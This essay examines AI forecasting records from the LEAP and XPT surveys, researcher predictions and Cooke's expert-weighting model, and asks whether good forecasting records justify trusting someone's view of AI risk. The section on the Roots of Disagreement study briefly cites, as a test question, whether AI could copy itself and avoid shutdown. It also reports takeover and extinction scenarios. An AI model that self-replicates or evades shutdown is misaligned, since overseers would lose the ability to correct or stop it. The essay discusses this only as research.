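The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed the best-publicised early result of its LEAP survey. It had described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. It then announced that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

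Two experts can both write 23% and still disagree about how likely a majority of the panel is to choose "rapid" in 2030. One may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose it, which rules out a majority. The other may think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The institute corrected its report in December.

The critique also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had AI doing half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. There was no option for AI that barely improved, so the list may have led people to expect more progress. One of LEAP's researchers replied that participants only had to pick the closest match, that some of them believed the slow scenario had already happened, and that no single question can cover everything. The first point is fair, but the list could still have raised participants'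 expectations. The dispute doesn't affect LEAP's benchmark questions, in which participants forecast a score on a named test.

In the surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. One question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another is when they will be able to do every occupation that way. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should be similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

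Sarma and colleagues suggest that the second date is later because it includes the time businesses need to adopt the technology. That is doubtful, because Grace's questionnaire told people to think about feasibility, not adoption. More likely, respondents pictured something different when they read "occupations". Rewording the question without changing the definition can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, people give later dates when asked how likely the event is by a given year than when asked in which year the chance will reach 50%.

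Comparing forecasts over time is safer than relying on any single date, because the question wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence should be as likely to move later as earlier, so a large shift by a whole field suggests that its earlier forecasts gave too little weight to continued improvement.

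The same researchers were no better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, more than a thousand of them estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives their median date as about 2054, but it happened less than two years after the survey.

### What prominent researchers' remarks lack

Forecasting tournaments have therefore not predicted AI well, and some company leaders came closer. The advantage of a tournament is that anyone can measure its errors. For example, LEAP's 10% forecast for 2027 turned out to be badly wrong about mathematics.

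Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see it in "the next year or year and a half". OpenAI, not DeepMind, released its solution twenty months later. Hassabis was about two months off if he was forecasting AI progress in general, far closer than LEAP's median expert, but he was wrong if he meant his own company's success. He gave no probability, so Mayland had to guess how seriously to take him. Mayland says this guess influenced his own 40% for 2030 more than anything else.

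Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". That counts against Marcus, but how much depends on the probability he had in mind, which he did not give. His Brier score would be 0.98 if he meant a 1% chance, or 0.64 if he was exaggerating and meant 20%.

Prominent researchers also choose which questions to answer, and usually nobody puts the same questions to their rivals. Marcus, LeCun, Sutskever and Amodei have all discussed the future of language models, but they have rarely forecast the same event by the same date, so we couldn't rank them even with a complete record of their remarks. No one routinely checks whether they do better than a straight line through recent results, which the XPT's participants failed to beat. For instance, Sutskever's remark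 that scaling would keep bringing improvements has held, but extending a line through the capability index would have given the same forecast and also estimated the size of the improvements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided most of these problems without a tournament. They agreed on an event and a deadline, wrote down their probabilities, and said beforehand how much the result would count. But they did this for only one competition, and Christiano wished for more bets, because a single result at two to one can do little to settle an argument about how AI improves.

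## How much the record should affect whose view of AI risk to trust

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from researchers who foresaw what larger models would do, and people who share their worry often cite that foresight as a reason to listen. The argument has four steps:

1. Some researchers predicted the returns to scale better than others.
2. Their success shows that they have better judgement about AI.
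3. Good judgement about AI's progress carries over to its dangers.
4. Their estimates of the risk therefore deserve more weight.

Critics run the same argument in reverse when they cite a failed promise as a reason to ignore a warning.

The first step is roughly true. Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern expected larger models to keep improving, while Marcus twice suggested that progress would soon stall and LeCun ruled out an ability that appeared within a year. But the five never gave probabilities for the same set of questions, so nobody can say how far apart their records are.

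### What a correct call about scaling is worth

Suppose a researcher with good judgement had a 70% chance of correctly predicting whether larger models would keep improving, and a researcher with ordinary judgement had a 50% chance. A correct prediction would then be 1.4 times as likely from the researcher with good judgement. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone had good judgement, one correct prediction would raise it to 58%. Five would raise it to 84%, but only if they were independent, and most predictions about scaling tend to be right or wrong together.

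A correct prediction may also come from temperament. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some people seem to expect upheaval in general, and they would have been right to expect a lot from larger models without knowing anything special about AI.

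### What prominent researchers think of the risk

Sutskever has one of the best early records on scale, and he takes the danger seriously. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike announced an OpenAI team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. They wrote that such AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", but gave no probability. Amodei has been right about the direction of progress, though he has sometimes predicted it too soon. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. LeCun has a poor record on scale and dismisses the danger. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

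A researcher's record on scaling is a good guide to their view of risk in these three cases, but not in others. Yoshua Bengio, who by Ng's account once advised against betting on scale, told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. Ng bet on scale years before most of the field, yet in 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Marcus doubts that language models lead to general intelligence, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a newsletter post that month, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he argued that mediocre, unreliable AI could do serious harm if enough people used it.

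Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public about AI because he had been wrong about how soon it might surpass people. He told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller.

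Seven prominent researchers are too few to measure a correlation between being right about scale and being worried about risk, and their risk estimates don't describe the same event. Hinton was talking about extinction, Bengio about catastrophe and Amodei about something vaguer. The cases do show that someone can be right about scale and relaxed about risk, or wrong about scale and worried.

A failed forecast matters most when an argument about risk depends on it. LeCun is calm about AI risk partly because he thinks today's models are less intelligent than a cat. His failed prediction about the pushed table weakens that reason, because it shows that he underestimated what such models could learn. He also argues that wanting to dominate is not part of being intelligent, and that engineers can build limits into a machine's goals. The failed prediction is not evidence for or against either of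 those arguments.

### What risk depends on besides capability

Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, breaks extinction by AI into three steps. People build human-level AI by 2100 (A), its goals lead it to want everyone dead (M), and it succeeds (K):

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(A)\times P(M\mid A)\times P(K\mid A, M)$$

Scaling mostly concerns the first factor. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results with the organisers, groups the teams' arguments under six headings, and scaling laws come up under only one. The other five cover whether AI would have the means to kill everyone, whether it would have a reason to, how suddenly it would arrive, whether its goals would match people's, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems.

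In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out which of these questions divide people. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

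The two groups agreed about capability. The concerned gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of such AI gives the risk once that AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned and 0.13% for the sceptics. The gap is still about 170-fold, so almost none of it comes from doubts about whether AI will become powerful.

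The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning.

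The participants also looked for questions, most due to be answered by 2030, that would bring the groups closer together. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be poor candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the two typical participants whom the institute compared, the answer should narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over the possible outcomes.

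A good record on scaling is more relevant to timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were not far apart on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a steep fall in population or well-being, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Someone who has repeatedly been right about the speed of AI progress deserves some trust on whether 2045 or 2450 is closer to the truth, though the answer also depends on more than the speed of progress.

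Faster progress does not always make people more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the study. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which was more capable than people had expected.

Hadshar reports a similar result from a survey after the XPT. The superforecasters who answered had given a median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.225%. When respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so about four-fifths of the gap remained on a log scale. That fraction is rough because only 23 experts answered and the survey worded the question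 slightly differently from the tournament.

People can know how to build AI without knowing much about these other questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. That doesn't prove that learning about safety makes people's estimates more accurate, since people who already fear AI have more reason to study the subject.

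### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

The XPT allows a direct check because the same people made short-run forecasts and estimated long-run risks. Hadshar reports that the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

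Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither the superforecasters' nor the experts' views much, although participants could win money for persuasive arguments. Humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

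When the first 38 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who had forecast the early 2020s well were about as worried about 2100 as those who had forecast them badly.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that a good short-run record shows whose view of AI risk to trust. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. The others covered topics such as hydrogen prices, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and skill at predicting those may have little to do with understanding AI.

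The participants were also too similar in skill. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the tournament had already left out most poor forecasters. Leaving them out hides correlations, as a basketball league hides the advantage of height because nearly all the players are tall. If the correlation in a varied population is r, and the spread of skill in the sample is a fraction u of the spread in that population, the correlation in the sample is

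$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if the sample has 30% of the full spread. Luck on the 38 questions would have reduced it further, and even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been statistically significant. A real link of moderate strength could therefore have gone undetected.

In the same tournament, superforecasters as a group underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and they also gave a lower risk of extinction. So the more worried group was more accurate on the AI questions. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation, which covers all 38 questions, because the experts' advantage on AI disappeared once the institute counted the other subjects too.

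This is also only one comparison, and the groups differed in many ways besides accuracy. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to one count that readers of the announcement discussed. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried for reasons unrelated to what made them better at forecasting benchmarks.

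### Cooke's classical model

In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method for weighting experts by their performance, which he calls the classical model. Researchers have used it more than 80 times, on subjects from volcanic eruptions to rising seas. In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) applied it to drug-resistant infections in four European countries. They asked experts about 30 unknown quantities, most of them future rates of resistance, and added 10 calibration questions whose answers the researchers knew but the experts did not.

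Experts answer each question with a range. In the simplest version, an expert gives three values and believes that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them. The method measures the mismatch as

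$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where N is the number of calibration questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each interval and p is the share that should have. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck.

With 20 calibration questions, a perfect result has two correct answers outside the expert's 5-to-95% ranges, one on each side. An expert with four correct answers outside the ranges, two on each side, and the rest evenly split scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with ten outside, five on each side, scores 0.00014.

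A second score, called information, rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can win by saying that resistance will be between 0 and 100%. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

$$w \propto \text{accuracy}\times\text{information}$$

Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy usually determines the weights because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which describes how the World Health Organization used the method for foodborne diseases, calls a twofold difference in information very noticeable. The accuracy scores of the two experts above differ more than 4,000-fold.

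Statisticians have questioned how well the method works. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that in an early comparison with simple averaging, both methods were judged by Cooke's own scores, on the same questions used to set the weights. Colson and colleagues cite later tests that are fairer because they used questions that hadn't helped set the weights.

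A harder problem for AI risk is finding suitable calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) distinguishes questions in the same field as the unknown quantity from "adjacent" questions, which are less closely related to it. Colson's team could test its experts on past rates of resistance, which is nearly the same subject as future rates, but nobody can test forecasters on previous encounters with AI more capable than people. Questions about benchmark scores are adjacent at best, and sceptics and people concerned about AI risk often agree about benchmarks anyway.

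AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a set of them provides less evidence than its size suggests. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) shows that if several answers share a cause that surprises everyone, even a perfectly calibrated expert does badly on all of them at once. In simulations, the standard score wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 calibration questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, by Calleo's baseline estimates. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

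### Weighting the two groups' estimates

Cooke's formula needs ranges, and many of the XPT's forecasts were single probabilities, so it can't be applied to them directly. The principle of giving more weight to whoever did better on known answers still can. If w is the weight on the experts, the combined risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is

$$R = w\times 3\% + (1-w)\times 0.38\%$$

Equal weights give 1.7%. If the four AI results discussed earlier were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, giving the experts 98% of the weight. But the results mostly reflect one surprise, so a simple correction is to count them as a single result of average strength. Taking the fourth root of 65 gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, or a weight of 74% on the experts.

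| How to treat the AI results | Weight on experts | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 50% | 1.7% |
| Count all four as one | 74% | 2.3% |
| Count all four as independent | 98% | 3.0% |

Even the most generous reading of the experts' record does not double the estimate. Any weighted average must fall between the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%, so if both are far too high or far too low, the average will be too.

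Choosing whom to include matters more than choosing the weights. Adding someone who puts the risk at 20%, with the same weight as each of the two groups, raises the average from 1.7% to 7.8%. The averaging method also matters. For the two groups alone, weighted equally, a geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any level, gives 1.1% instead of 1.7%.

The risk estimates themselves are unreliable. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but acknowledged that forecasts of very unlikely events had received little study. The estimates of the XPT's two groups differ only eightfold, so even a small effect of this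 kind could be larger than the effect of any weighting.

Some decisions don't depend on whose view of AI risk gets more weight. Hadshar reports that the XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons slightly ahead of AI when they imagined allocating $50 billion from scratch. One of the sceptics in the institute's later study wrote that even a 1% risk was high.

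### Whom to defer to

The case for deferring to domain experts is that they know the technology and, in the XPT, underestimated its progress less. The main objection is that being called an expert can mean little. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and was more worried than most, wrote that he noticed nobody in his part of it with substantial expertise in machine learning. It seemed to him that the organisers had chosen experts for having some respectable publication on catastrophic risk. Experts who volunteer for months of debate about such risks may also be unusual. A reader of the XPT announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

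Superforecasters have proved their skill at forecasting, and they have less professional stake in AI being important. The XPT gives another reason to favour them. For questions that nobody could check soon, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, because people who do this well also tend to be more accurate on short-run questions. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were in that group. But superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another, and much of their advantage in predicting answers came from predicting each other's.

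Superforecasters have also proven their skill mostly on political and economic events within a year or two. Some forecasters with excellent records disagree with them about AI risk. A commenter on the announcement listed four forecasters or groups that Alexander had singled out, two tentatively, as likely to be unusually good. Three of them, Samotsvety, Metaculus and Peter Wildeford, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter did not know the estimate of the fourth, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute.

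Narayanan and colleagues would stop deferring to industry insiders altogether. They argued in 2024 that access to unreleased models puts insiders at most a few months ahead, which hardly matters for a forecast three years out. They also wrote that technical skill adds little to crude extrapolation, and that universities have as much of that skill as companies do. When whistleblowers warned about safety, most of what they knew about the models turned out to be the same speculation everyone else relied on. Narayanan and Kapoor went further that year in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". They argued that no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to supply a base rate, and that no theory supplies one either, so the published figures are guesses presented with unwarranted precision.

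Some insiders have since forecast capability better than outsiders did, which weakens the claim that insiders know little more than anyone else. It doesn't answer the objection about risk, which nobody has a record of forecasting. Most people also can't assess the arguments for themselves. As *Tools for deferring gracefully* argues, there are too many important questions for anyone to study them all, so everyone has to rely on other people for some conclusions. But when many people copy the same few sources, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

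Alexander weighed both the XPT's results and the arguments behind them. Before the tournament, he put the risk of extinction from AI at about 33%. He found no serious flaw in the tournament's design and thought its results should change his estimate. Then he read McCluskey's account of the discussions, in which one participant doubted AI because it seemed a mystery how a machine could understand causes. Alexander found such arguments weak, so he lowered his estimate only to 20 to 25%. He is open about how he reached this compromise, but it depends on his being a better judge of the arguments than the people who made them.

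In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) proposed looking at individuals' track records. Eliezer Yudkowsky had by then expressed near-certainty that AI would kill everyone, while Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. Garfinkel collected some of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.

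One of the examples about scale is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers having a deep insight and building a world-changing AI in a basement, with little computing power. Hanson put more weight on compute and data, and Garfinkel thinks the following decade fit Hanson's view better. Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. Garfinkel concluded that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought hard about the subject.

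Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked out Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. His list can therefore show that Yudkowsky has been overconfident, but not how often. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned his work from before 2003.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who says something new will have a mixed record. People who make no bold claims have no embarrassing misses, so judging people by their misses favours those who say little. He would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone's. He also warned against confusing the probability someone reaches by their own reasoning with the one they reach after allowing for other people's opinions. Hinton, for example, has already lowered his public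 estimate of 10 to 20% to allow for opinions like the sceptics', so anyone who averages it with the sceptics' estimates counts the sceptics twice.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, work to prevent a pandemic from ending humanity makes a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, that work makes a difference in more than half of futures. A funder who believed the lower figure would value the same project about 5,000 times as much as one who believed the higher figure.

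Ngo proposed dividing resources among thinkers instead of averaging their beliefs. A funder would give each of several thinkers a share of the budget based on how good their past advice had been, and spend it as that thinker recommends. An overconfident adviser then does limited damage, because someone who is 90% sure that a problem is urgent often recommends the same work as someone who is 45% sure. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that the funder still needs a way to set the shares, and that cutting an adviser's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. He thought that past beliefs were a poor guide to the value of someone's advice, but still useful because outsiders can check them, whereas almost nobody can work out what would have happened if people had followed the advice.
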